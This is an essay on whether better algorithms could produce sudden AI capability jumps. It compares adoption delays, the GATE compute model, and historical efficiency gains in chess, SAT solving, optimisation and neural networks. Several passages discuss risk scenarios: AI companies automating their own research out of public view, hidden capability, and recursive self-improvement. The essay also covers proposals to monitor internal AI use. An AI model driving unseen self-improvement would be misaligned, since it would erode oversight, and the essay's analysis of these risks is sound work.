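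In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they stress that "normal" does not mean unimportant, comparing AI to electricity and predicting profound effects. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to shape them, and that obstacles outside the technology will slow deployment however capable the models become. Air traffic controllers, for example, still rely on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

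They also insist that having access to a technology is different from adopting it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day, a clear case of capability overhang. But they also report that the use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, which picked the type of model automatically. This partly undercuts their point, because users did not have to learn anything. Some lags of this kind come from faults in a product, which a company can fix in one update, and they should not be grouped with lags in rebuilding a factory or changing a law.

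The original essay's estimate of AI use has also dated quickly. It cited a finding that generative AI took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of American working hours in August 2024. The tracker's figure for May 2026 is 6.3%, almost double the top of that range, but nearly 94% of working hours still don't involve AI.

*ai is not normal technology* (2026) argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not show that AI resembles past technologies, since something unprecedented could also start slowly.

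The most serious reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, which also wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor looked at cautious institutions, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for sepsis, but doctors had started asking ChatGPT about their patients without waiting for approval. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used AI for help with diagnosis. The two surveys presumably asked about different things, and neither figure measures how often the AI's answer changed a treatment.

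The more important part of the reply is that AI could become dangerous without being widely adopted. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the key users are the AI companies themselves, along with governments and armed forces. AI companies have expert users, few regulations to satisfy and a strong incentive to use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. If that research then produces much better models, slow adoption by hospitals and insurers will not hold them back. Even then, the group expects a smooth curve that becomes very steep, not a discontinuity. It compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

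Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI, so self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence. The evidence from electricity, computers and AI so far supports them on deployment across the economy, but much less on work inside a laboratory, where the firm that makes the new tool is also its first user. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

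## Which causes of delay apply to algorithms

Steam, electric drive and office computers all took decades to raise productivity. A new algorithm faces three delays, and whether that record is relevant to AI depends on which one we mean. Somebody has to find the method, then a laboratory has to train a system with it, and then firms have to reorganise their work around what the system can do.

Productivity statistics mostly reflect the reorganising. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier industrial revolutions, in which technical capability, commercial scale and labour-market adjustment were distinct stages. But the overhang argument is about finding better algorithms and training models with them. The history of American factories between 1882 and 1929 gives a good idea of how long customers take to change, but almost no information about how soon a laboratory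 will find a better training method or how much better it will be.

The record could still matter for laboratories if the causes that delayed factories also delay laboratories, so it helps to consider each cause separately.

### Six causes of delay

Old equipment was probably the biggest obstacle to electric drive. Owners with working steam plants gained little by scrapping them, and steam's share of American factory power rose from about 50% in 1869 to 80% in 1899. Chips mostly avoid this problem because an old chip can run a new program, so a laboratory with a better algorithm does not need to wait for its machines to wear out. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chips, by then four years old, had begun to soar because demand was high enough to keep even older chips fully used.

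Knowledge can delay a switch, as equipment can. In *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, Atkeson and Kehoe (2006) built a model in which each factory gradually learns to get more out of the technology it started with. From data on how American plants open, grow and close, they infer that this learning goes on for at least 20 years. The more a plant has learned, the later it switches. In the model, a transition is slow only if people have built up a lot of knowledge about the old technology. It is faster where technology was already changing quickly, because people learn less about a technology that will soon be obsolete.

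That describes AI laboratories well, because they replace their models several times a year. Customer firms vary more. In the model, information technology spreads as slowly as electric drive did only if over half the workforce is in organisations whose business practices are more than 60 years old. This condition is demanding, which gives some reason to expect offices to change faster than factories did.

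Expensive inputs also slowed factories, which had to wait for cheap electricity. Compute is expensive too, but a laboratory needs less of it once it has a more efficient algorithm. Cost is a bigger obstacle for customers. Second Thoughts describes engineers who spend hundreds of dollars a day on coding agents, and providers that have tightened their usage limits. It also estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold a year. Price should therefore be a short-lived obstacle for any fixed task, although firms that always want the best model will keep paying a lot.

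Laboratories already employ people who understand training methods, but many customers lack the skills to use AI well. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that generative AI's effects on productivity and employment look modest in labour force surveys and administrative data but larger in experiments. It suggests that labour markets adjust slowly, and that training needs and company policies delay or restrict use. Suppliers can do some of the teaching. OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, much as Detroit Edison sent engineers into factories in 1905.

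Redesigning work took factories a long time, but it hardly delays a laboratory that swaps one training method for another, because the same people keep running the same machines. For customers, redesigning work is probably the main cause of delay. David and Wright stress conceptual changes in how people define tasks and products, as well as new layouts and procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast, so the bottleneck is elsewhere, and is often a regulation.

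Regulation mostly slows customers' adoption of AI, especially in fields such as medicine and law. So far, few rules limit what a laboratory may train and use internally.

Both groups are delayed when they depend on inventions that don't exist yet. Steam needed high-pressure engines, and electric drive needed machine tools with built-in motors. A new training method usually needs refinements before it beats a mature one, and customers need products built around the resulting model.

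| Cause of delay | Laboratory adopting a new algorithm | Customer firm adopting the resulting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Old equipment in service | Hardly at all | Some, mainly old software and habits |
| Expensive inputs | Little, since the algorithm saves compute | Some, for heavy use of the best models |
| Missing skills | Little | Yes |
| Redesign of work | Little | Yes, probably the main cause |
| Regulation | Little so far | Yes, in some industries |
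| Missing later inventions | Yes | Yes |

The entries in the laboratory column would change if a laboratory handed much of its research to AI, because the laboratory would then have to reorganise its work like any other customer.

### Better software reaches every chip

The economic model in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes the difference between chips and factories precise. Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI, and GATE simulates how investment in AI could automate work and change economic growth. Its equation for effective compute has three terms:

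yearly change in E = g × E − δ × E + I × P × S

As before, E is effective compute and S is algorithmic efficiency. The yearly growth rate of S is g, δ is the share of hardware that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, I is spending on new chips, and P is how much compute a dollar of new chips buys. Better algorithms raise g, which multiplies the whole stock of hardware, whereas better chips raise P, which multiplies only this year's purchases.

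Epoch AI puts δ at about 30% a year. At that rate, the owners of a stock of 100 units must buy 30 units a year to replace what they lose. An algorithm that is twice as efficient makes the stock equivalent to 200 units as soon as the owners install it. If chipmakers instead double the compute that a dollar buys, the owners get 60 units a year for the same money. Their stock rises to 130 after one year, 151 after two and 166 after three, and it approaches 200 without reaching it.

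Electric drive spread as better chips do, through new equipment. Atkeson and Kehoe assume that each plant uses the technology available when it was built, so a better factory design helps only those who build a new factory. This seems the strongest reason not to use the forty years of electrification to forecast how long better algorithms will take to spread.

The difference is smaller when the stock of chips is growing fast. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If sales had always grown at that rate, chips from the past twelve months would make up 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold, and a better chip would soon make up most of the stock. The difference matters most when chip supply stalls, because growth can then come only from better software.

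A laboratory with more effective compute also needs time to train a better model. In GATE, the largest training run grows only as the laboratory adds compute to it each day. Suppose a laboratory finishes a 90-day run and then finds a method that is ten times as efficient. It can match its old model in nine days, but training a model with ten times the effective compute still takes 90 days on the same machines.

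Better methods for running an existing model can avoid this wait and could take effect in days. GATE assumes that a hundredfold increase in the compute used per task can substitute for a tenfold to hundredfold increase in training compute. This trade works only within limits, and Epoch AI thinks it rarely extends beyond a few factors of ten.

An algorithm's efficiency also depends on the chip that runs it, as Prytkova and Vannuccini (2020) argue in *On the Basis of Brain*. Conventional processors follow instructions in sequence and can run almost anything, but they are inefficient at neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. Chipmakers responded with processors that are specialised for neural networks but less flexible. A better way to train neural networks will probably run well on these chips, but a very different kind of algorithm might not. People who imagine a large discovery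 overhang usually have that second kind in mind.

### What still takes time in a laboratory

The need for experiments delays new algorithms. A method that works in a small test may fail in a large run, so a careful laboratory tries it at several sizes before committing most of its machines. These experiments need compute, and in an analysis of how long it takes to get more compute, Epoch AI warns that slower growth would make new algorithms harder to find. Renting a few hundred chips takes almost no time, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. An algorithm that runs on the existing stock of chips avoids these waits, unlike one that needs a new kind of chip.

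Data may take longer still to gather, and GATE does not include this delay. Narayanan told his World Bank audience that learning from the internet was over and that AI must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. On this view, finding and reorganising are not fully separate, since a laboratory needs customers to use its systems before it can improve them.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, debated how much this matters. Cotra asked whether a system trained on games, code and simulations might learn general skills that transfer to messier tasks. Narayanan agreed that this would be strong evidence against his speed limit. He also pointed out that mistakes do more harm in some tasks than in others. For example, an AI can fairly safely make mistakes in a research report, but not when spending a customer's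 money.

Chip counts can also mislead because chips from different makers are not fully interchangeable. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the launch missed its planned date in May 2025.

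Accounts differ on why DeepSeek's next model, V4, was delayed. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* reports that, according to a social media account linked to Chinese state television, the company spent months reworking its software for Huawei chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* gives a failed training run as the likely cause, and attributes it to the pressure on DeepSeek to prove that Chinese chips were good enough. Either way, the company lost months getting software to work on unfamiliar hardware. Huawei later adapted its chips to run V4, but the South China Morning Post reported that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

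Finally, the training run takes time. In a comment on *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, a member of Epoch AI says that recent large runs, such as Meta's Llama 3, often take up to 90 days, and that runs have grown about 30% longer each year. Extending that trend would give nine-month runs by the end of the decade. Another Epoch AI estimate is 20% a year, which would give runs of roughly six months. A laboratory that wanted to exploit a discovery quickly could choose a shorter run, but the model would be weaker.

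### From a published method to a changed workplace

Suppose a university group publishes a better way to train language models, and a large laboratory reads the paper the same day. The laboratory needs four months of experiments to check the method and find good settings. It then trains a model for 90 days, as Meta did for Llama 3, and spends two more months on further training and safety tests. The four-month and two-month figures are guesses, but on this schedule the model would go on sale about nine months after publication.

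If none of the laboratory's chips suited the method, it might lose several more months, as DeepSeek did. If it had to buy tens of thousands of new chips, that would add about half a year, based on Epoch AI's figures.

People don't always use a new ability once it is released. ChatGPT's users mostly ignored its "thinking" models until GPT-5 began to pick the model for them. Regular use can therefore come more than a year after release, or almost immediately if the company can have the product choose the model for users.

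Changing a workplace takes much longer, and the surveys of 2026 suggest that most firms have barely started. If reorganising takes only five years after the model goes on sale, the nine months from publication to release are about an eighth of the whole delay. If it takes 20 years, as learning did for Atkeson and Kehoe's factories, those nine months are less than 4%.

A dramatic discovery would therefore bring the economic effects forward only slightly. If the laboratory rushed to release the model after three months instead of nine, the workplace might change six months sooner, in a process that takes at least five years. Losing those six months would matter a great deal to anyone who needed to test the model before its release.

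### Gradual effects and hidden capability

There is a good case for expecting gradual economic effects even after a sudden gain in capability. Redesign, regulation and missing skills would still slow customers down, and a better algorithm would not weaken these obstacles much. In the debate with Cotra, Narayanan predicts that the effect on the rest of the world will be gradual whatever happens inside AI companies, and that it will be decades before AI largely runs companies.

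The main weakness of this forecast is that an AI system might do much of the work of reorganising a firm around it, which a motor could not do for a factory. It could write the software that connects it to the firm's records, draft new procedures and train the staff. That would weaken three of the causes in the table: missing skills, the redesign of work and some of the missing inventions. It would do much less to reduce delays caused by regulation or by managers who do not trust the system with expensive decisions. New firms might also overtake old ones, because in Atkeson and Kehoe's model the organisations with the least knowledge to lose switch first.

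The workplace figures so far show little sign of such a shortcut. But they mostly measure what people did with earlier systems, so they are weak evidence about an AI that could manage its own introduction.

Cotra, like the AI Futures Project, objects that Narayanan focuses on the wrong adopters. The time until AI replaces every job depends on the most cautious users, such as hospitals and law firms. She wants to know where the first explosive consequences might appear, and rules that slow helpful uses will not constrain people who intend harm.

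A gap between capability and use can also hide how far capability has advanced. According to Second Thoughts, in spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers could use its strongest model, Mythos, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity. Productivity statistics could not have detected that model's abilities. Cotra worries most about a case in which companies use AI almost entirely to build better AI. The outside world would then see few effects for a while, followed by a sudden change when the companies applied their AI to other work.

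Cotra proposed measuring what happens inside the companies. She asked Narayanan to imagine internal records showing AI systems rapidly taking on the work of team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving significant sums of money. He said this would be strong evidence that would substantially change his views, and he strongly supported the proposal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also recommends that laboratories track how much of their own research AI has automated, because outside estimates based on indirect signals would be far less reliable. It notes that a laboratory may be reluctant to share these figures while its competitors keep theirs private.

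## New programs on old machines: how large past gaps were

A discovery overhang can be measured once someone has found the missing method. An experimenter can run a program from a later decade on the earlier machine and compare the result with what people achieved on it at the time. Researchers have done this for chess and logic problems, and have made similar comparisons for industrial planning and neural networks.

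### Chess on a 1990s home computer

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match under standard tournament conditions. IBM's *Deep Blue* attributes the win to brute force. The machine had 480 chips made only for chess and searched about 200 million positions a second. Twelve years later, a program called Pocket Fritz 4 won a grandmaster-level tournament on a mobile phone while searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second, according to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*. Programs do different amounts of work on each position, so the ten-thousandfold difference only roughly measures the compute saved.

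In a forum post, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke made a more careful estimate with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. Hippke played it in about 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. The results gave Stockfish's rating at each level of compute, which Hippke matched to the home computers of different years. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 on the equivalent of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994.

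A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke used Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of general speed ratings, and moved the date when Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer to 1997. Home computers running the programs of their own day reached that level only in about 2006. The 1997 date may be a little late, because according to the post's table, Stockfish needs roughly 80,000 positions per move to play at 2850, and a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could search that many in about 13 seconds. Hippke puts the largest gap at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

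A better program would have brought the defeat of the world chess champion forward by three years at most, because IBM made up for much of the gap with special chips. It would have had a bigger effect on how many machines could play that well, since any good desktop computer could have done what took a supercomputer in 1997.

The gap was smaller on very slow machines. Halving Stockfish's search from 17.5 million positions per move lowers its rating by 14 points, but halving it from 8,500 lowers it by 335. Programs built on neural networks adapt even less well to slow hardware. On a 200 MHz Pentium, Leela Chess Zero needs about twice as much compute as Stockfish to play at a 3000 rating, and a large network might not run on such a machine.

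Hippke also tried old programs on new hardware. Rebel 6, from a family of programs that had won a world computer championship in 1992, lost all 1,000 of its games against a current Stockfish, so Hippke could not calculate how much extra compute it would have needed. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke found that the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the 2021 version. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over the same period. Hippke concluded that better programs explained 50 to 70% of the gain in playing strength, though all the games were very fast.

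Over a longer period, Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, perhaps half of it due to hardware. Progress was smooth from the 1960s until about 2008, when the program Deep Rybka 3 took the lead and the top ratings jumped. At least part of the jump was probably real. Hippke dismisses it as a quirk of one rating list, but Grace found it in three lists, two of which had not changed their hardware at the time.

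### A contest between old solvers and old computers

The chess result could be peculiar to chess. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran a similar test on the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers for jobs such as checking chip designs.

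One team ran three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor, and the other ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number of problems solved, with the average in brackets.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 37–73 (53) | 71–93 (80) |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 77–106 (94) | 188–195 (191) |

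On average, new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. If we count every problem that at least one solver in a group solved, both groups solved 124.

The bottom right of the table is more informative for the overhang question. From a baseline of 53 solved problems, new software alone added 41 and new hardware alone added 27, for a total of 68, while changing both added 138. About half of the improvement therefore appeared only when new software ran on new hardware, so it was unavailable in 1999. This may be partly because developers tune solvers for the machines they own. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT competition, did best on the new computer but was the worst of the three modern solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect its data structures and tuning are the cause, but they have no firm explanation. They also warn that other problem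 sets might give different results.

Much of the progress in SAT solving came from solvers that learn from dead ends, which began to appear in the late 1990s. When a trial assignment fails, such a solver works out why and adds a rule to avoid repeating the mistake. Grasp, an early learning solver from 1996, solved 73 of the problems on the 1999 computer, while Satz, a 1998 solver of the older type, solved nine on the 2019 computer. Two decades of better hardware did not make up for Satz's lack of learning, but in other cases they could. One of the older-type solvers written by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, helped by a program that simplified each formula first, solved 45 problems on the 2019 computer, while his learning solver solved 31 on the 1999 one.

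Solving times for individual formulas have changed in even bigger steps. In figures that Grace collected, the best solver took 1,805 seconds on one formula in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, while every solver tried up to 2008 failed on another. Yet the average time in SAT competitions fell by only 5 to 15% a year. Whether progress looks steady depends partly on how many problems the measure averages over.

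### Eighty-two years to one minute

The best-known figure for this kind of progress comes from *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report to the US President by his council of science advisers, PCAST. The report cites an example from the optimisation researcher Martin Grötschel in linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under many constraints. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

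Slides from Gurobi (2017), a company that sells optimisation software, show where the second number comes from. On one fixed computer, a model with 1.6 million variables took 29.8 days to solve with the 1988 version of a commercial solver, 1.5 hours with the 1997 version and 59.1 seconds with the 2003 version. The solver became 480 times faster in the first nine years and about 90 times faster in the next six, so its speed roughly doubled each year in both periods.

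A 1988 computer running the 2003 solver would have needed about 16 hours instead of 82 years. That would have been an enormous discovery overhang, but I doubt a model that size would have fitted into a 1988 computer's memory.

The example is also hand-picked. *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware*, a question-and-answer page, notes that the council introduced it as just one example, and Grace thought Grötschel had very likely chosen it for its large speed-up. More generally, Thompson and Sherry (2022) complain in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* that many bold claims about algorithms rest on poor data or a few narrow problems.

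However, a broader test gives almost the same rate. Robert Bixby, then head of Gurobi, timed successive solvers on 1,892 real-world problems in a related field, integer programming, and found that speed doubled about every 13 months for 21 years. He had a commercial reason to show fast progress, but he used fixed hardware. Progress was uneven, with some releases bringing more than five times as much as others. In one type of linear programming, solvers became 3,300 times faster before 2004 and then hardly improved until 2011.

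Grace's survey covered SAT, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. Algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as hardware, and most of the curves were fairly smooth on a scale of years. If hardware improves 32-fold in a decade, doubling every two years, that range implies a gain from algorithms of about 6-fold to 32-fold. Grace advised treating the estimates as optimistic, because people tend to measure and report on problems where progress is fast. Some of the data also came from advocacy, such as a report arguing for more spending on large simulations.

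### Neural networks that waited for chips

Early neural network research had the opposite problem, a good method without suitable machines. Researchers had the main ingredients of modern image recognition by the end of the 1980s, but conventional processors were far too slow to train large networks, and most of the field preferred other methods for two decades.

Manufacturers developed graphics chips for video games. The chips do thousands of simple calculations at once, which neural networks also require. In 2007 Nvidia released tools that let programmers use its graphics chips for other work. Brundage counts these chips among the developments that sped up several branches of AI.

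AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 25% for everyone else. In an email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of image-recognition networks, wrote that the winners had used "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop", a type of network and a training procedure that were both decades old. LeCun credited their success to very efficient code for graphics chips, which let them train a model in about a week on a single machine. They spent eight months trying out refinements.

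Image recognition had a short hardware overhang. Programmable graphics chips had been on sale for five years before AlexNet, but the large set of labelled photographs it learned from dates only from 2009, so the team could hardly have built it more than three years earlier.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, called this pattern "the hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that name. She argued that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks lacked suitable hardware for decades, until graphics chips developed for video games turned out to work well for them.

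If good ideas often can't be used until suitable chips exist, then at many times the surplus is in ideas rather than hardware, and those ideas come into use gradually as better hardware gets cheaper. But the hardware lottery also suggests that researchers neglect methods that run badly on today's chips. One of those methods could still cause an unexpected jump, unless it needs chips that nobody has made yet.

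#### From AlexNet to 2019

Once neural networks had suitable chips, the algorithms improved quickly. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained later networks until each matched the score of AlexNet, a 2012 network, and counted the operations. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times fewer, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Hardware following Moore's law, the long-running trend of doubling every two years, would have improved 11-fold in the same period. With that saving in operations, AlexNet's week of training could have taken under four hours on the same machine.

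The gain came in five moderate steps. GoogLeNet, in 2014, was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet, and no later network was more than about 2.6 times as efficient as the previous record holder. At the average rate, a 4.3-fold gain would take 2.8 years. It took about two, so GoogLeNet put the field less than a year ahead of trend.

The 44-fold figure is somewhat sensitive to how the networks were trained. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to about 30-fold. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule of the later networks often raised their measured efficiency two to four times.

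Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates progress, because it measures progress only after a capability exists and so leaves out the breakthrough that created it. They guess that scaling up an earlier game-playing method to AlphaGo's level could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They may be right, but nobody could have run the experiment to test this.

Some of the 44-fold gain also depended on computers that did not exist in 2012. The most efficient network in the comparison was EfficientNet, and its designers credit much of its performance to an automated search over possible designs. Such a search requires training many networks, but Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run.

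### Methods that pay off only at scale

For language models, the compute that a better method saves is often not a fixed factor, although we have treated it as one so far. Until 2017 the standard design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, compares all the words in a passage with one another directly, and nearly all language models now use it.

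Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both designs at a range of small sizes, up to 29 million adjustable numbers. They recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, at each level of compute. Above a floor that no model can get below, the loss falls as a power of compute. If the LSTM's loss above the floor is A × C^(−a) and the Transformer's is B × C^(−b), then the factor of compute that the Transformer saves is

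f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

where C is the compute that the LSTM uses. If a and b are equal, the power of C is zero and the saving is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the saving grows with compute. Suppose, for example, that a/b is 0.75. Then every 10,000-fold increase in compute makes the saving ten times larger.

In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At 2017 training budgets, the factor was about 77. Extending the curves to 2023 budgets, and using a Transformer without later refinements, gives a factor of 352.

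A researcher in 2012 with perfect knowledge of the Transformer would have gained a good deal on the machines of the time, but far less than 352-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress they reviewed could be worth only about 20-fold for a training run of 10¹⁶ operations. Anson Ho and others had earlier estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023, based on models whose size grew every year.

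Other refinements mattered much less. Gundlach and colleagues tested newer activation functions, position encodings, normalisation, learning schedules and optimisers, which together gave less than a tenfold saving. Most gave less than twofold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects, including the switch from the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the combination gave 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate an overhang.

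The benefit of one other change depended on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others, then at OpenAI, published advice on how to split a training budget between a bigger model and more data. Two years later DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that developers should increase both equally. The two recipes perform about the same in small runs but differ in large ones, and at 2023 budgets the correction is worth an estimated 3.7-fold gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, plausibly explains the two-year delay by noting that the mistake hardly mattered until training runs became huge, and that finding it required a series of expensive runs. The overhang lasted only a short time after runs became big enough to create it.

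Scale dependence also makes progress look steadier than it is. If developers switch to the Transformer once, never improve it again, and train with more compute every year, their efficiency measured against the LSTM keeps rising even though the algorithm hasn't changed. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example in which efficiency grows 63% a year against the LSTM and not at all against an ordinary Transformer. They see long periods of small refinements and rare changes of design beneath the smooth curve. This makes it harder to estimate how fast algorithms are improving now.

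The numbers for large budgets are extrapolations across several factors of ten. Researchers have also spent much more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. I trust the finding that the gap grows with scale more than the figure of 352.

### Better data on the same budget

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, experimented with training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2025 recipe on 2019 text, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ operations. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

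At the largest budget, the newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of roughly 44-fold over six years.

Much of the data gain looks like a true discovery overhang. The 2019 collection contained about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The later collections draw on scrapes of the whole web, filtered with trained classifiers to pick out the text that helps models most. A good share of that text was already online in 2019, and machines that could train on it already existed, but people did not know which text to keep.

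Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so bad text crowds out good, whereas a big model can learn from a lot of mediocre text and still benefit. They also think that compute savings understate the value of better recipes. Much of that work let developers use more compute by keeping large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Such improvements help almost not at all with a small, fixed amount of compute.

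The forum post on algorithmic progress makes a similar comparison in dollars. Training OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Training Nanochat, a small modern system that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, costs $73. The post's author, who admits to having no experience training such models, guesses that the 600-fold saving comes from cheaper hardware (sixfold), better learning methods (fivefold), software tuned to the chips (2.5-fold) and data (eightfold). Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold. If those guesses are right, OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 for about $430 in 2019 had it known what Nanochat's developer knew.

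### How much lay unused

Four of these cases allow a comparison at a common yearly rate.

| Task | Period | Compute saved by better methods | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2021 | 32-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Language models, small training runs | 2019–2025 | about 44-fold | 1.9-fold |
| One production-planning model | 1988–2003 | 43,500-fold | 2.0-fold |

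The yearly rates are fairly close for such different tasks. At 1.5-fold to 2-fold a year, a program from ten years in the future would need about 60 to 1,000 times less compute than the current one. Hippke's estimate for chess in the 1990s, a factor of 100 to 1,000, is within that range. So in hindsight, fields where researchers were making progress usually had a large discovery overhang.

Much less of it was available to anyone at the time. Developers found some of the improvements by running experiments on faster machines, as with EfficientNet, and some worked well only on those machines, as with modern SAT solvers. The rest came from many separate ideas. Even the Transformer, the biggest design change in the language-model studies, was a smaller step than the 77-fold figure suggests, because Gundlach and colleagues compared it with a generic LSTM of the kind available in 2012. Hernandez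 and Brown compared it with Google's translation system from a year earlier and found a ninefold reduction in compute.

One good idea in these neural-network studies therefore typically improved on the best existing method by a factor of two to ten. If the trend is a doubling every year, a tenfold gain equals about three years of progress. To get a hundredfold gain, a laboratory would have had to make nearly seven years' worth of discoveries at once.

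SAT solving is a reason not to be too reassured by these averages. Some of the older solvers gained a lot from the 2019 computer, but Satz went from seven solved problems to only nine. A multiple of compute is a poor measure of how far Satz lagged behind solvers that learn from dead ends, and yearly efficiency figures could miss a similar gap in AI.

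## Idle chips and algorithmic gains in AI, 2023 to 2026

Experimenters can measure a discovery overhang in chess or SAT solving because somebody has since written a better program. Nobody can do that yet for the AI systems of 2026, but researchers can estimate how much AI hardware is idle and how fast methods are improving on the hardware in use, and check whether any recent advance counts as a jump.

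### Idle chips and wasteful chips

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, define idle compute as chips that are switched off or not in use, including spares kept for breakdowns, machines that are down, and new racks that nobody has started using. They want AI companies to publish how they divide up their chips' time. Their sample disclosure, whose figures only illustrate the format, lists 7% as idle, 64% as research on capabilities and 19% as serving customers. They think even robust auditing would leave an error of about 6%, almost as large as the idle share in their example.

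If the idle share really were 7%, putting every idle chip to work would raise a company's compute by about 7.5%. Better methods would deliver the same gain in about two weeks if algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year. Even if a third of the chips were idle, using them all would bring a smaller gain than three months of algorithmic progress.

The leading laboratories are also unlikely to have many idle chips, because they are paying a premium for more. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second, and that the company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Rents for four-year-old H100 chips are also rising, which suggests a shortage. Neither fact shows what share of chips is in use worldwide, and some owners may have chips they cannot yet power or connect.

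Dean and Larsen propose that companies log chip-hours, which would count a chip as fully used even if it spent half of every second waiting for data from other chips. As a hypothetical example, suppose the chips in a training run do useful arithmetic 40% of the time. Raising that to 60% would get 50% more work from the same chips. A method that reached the same score with a tenth of the operations would be a tenfold gain, about the size the overhang argument needs.

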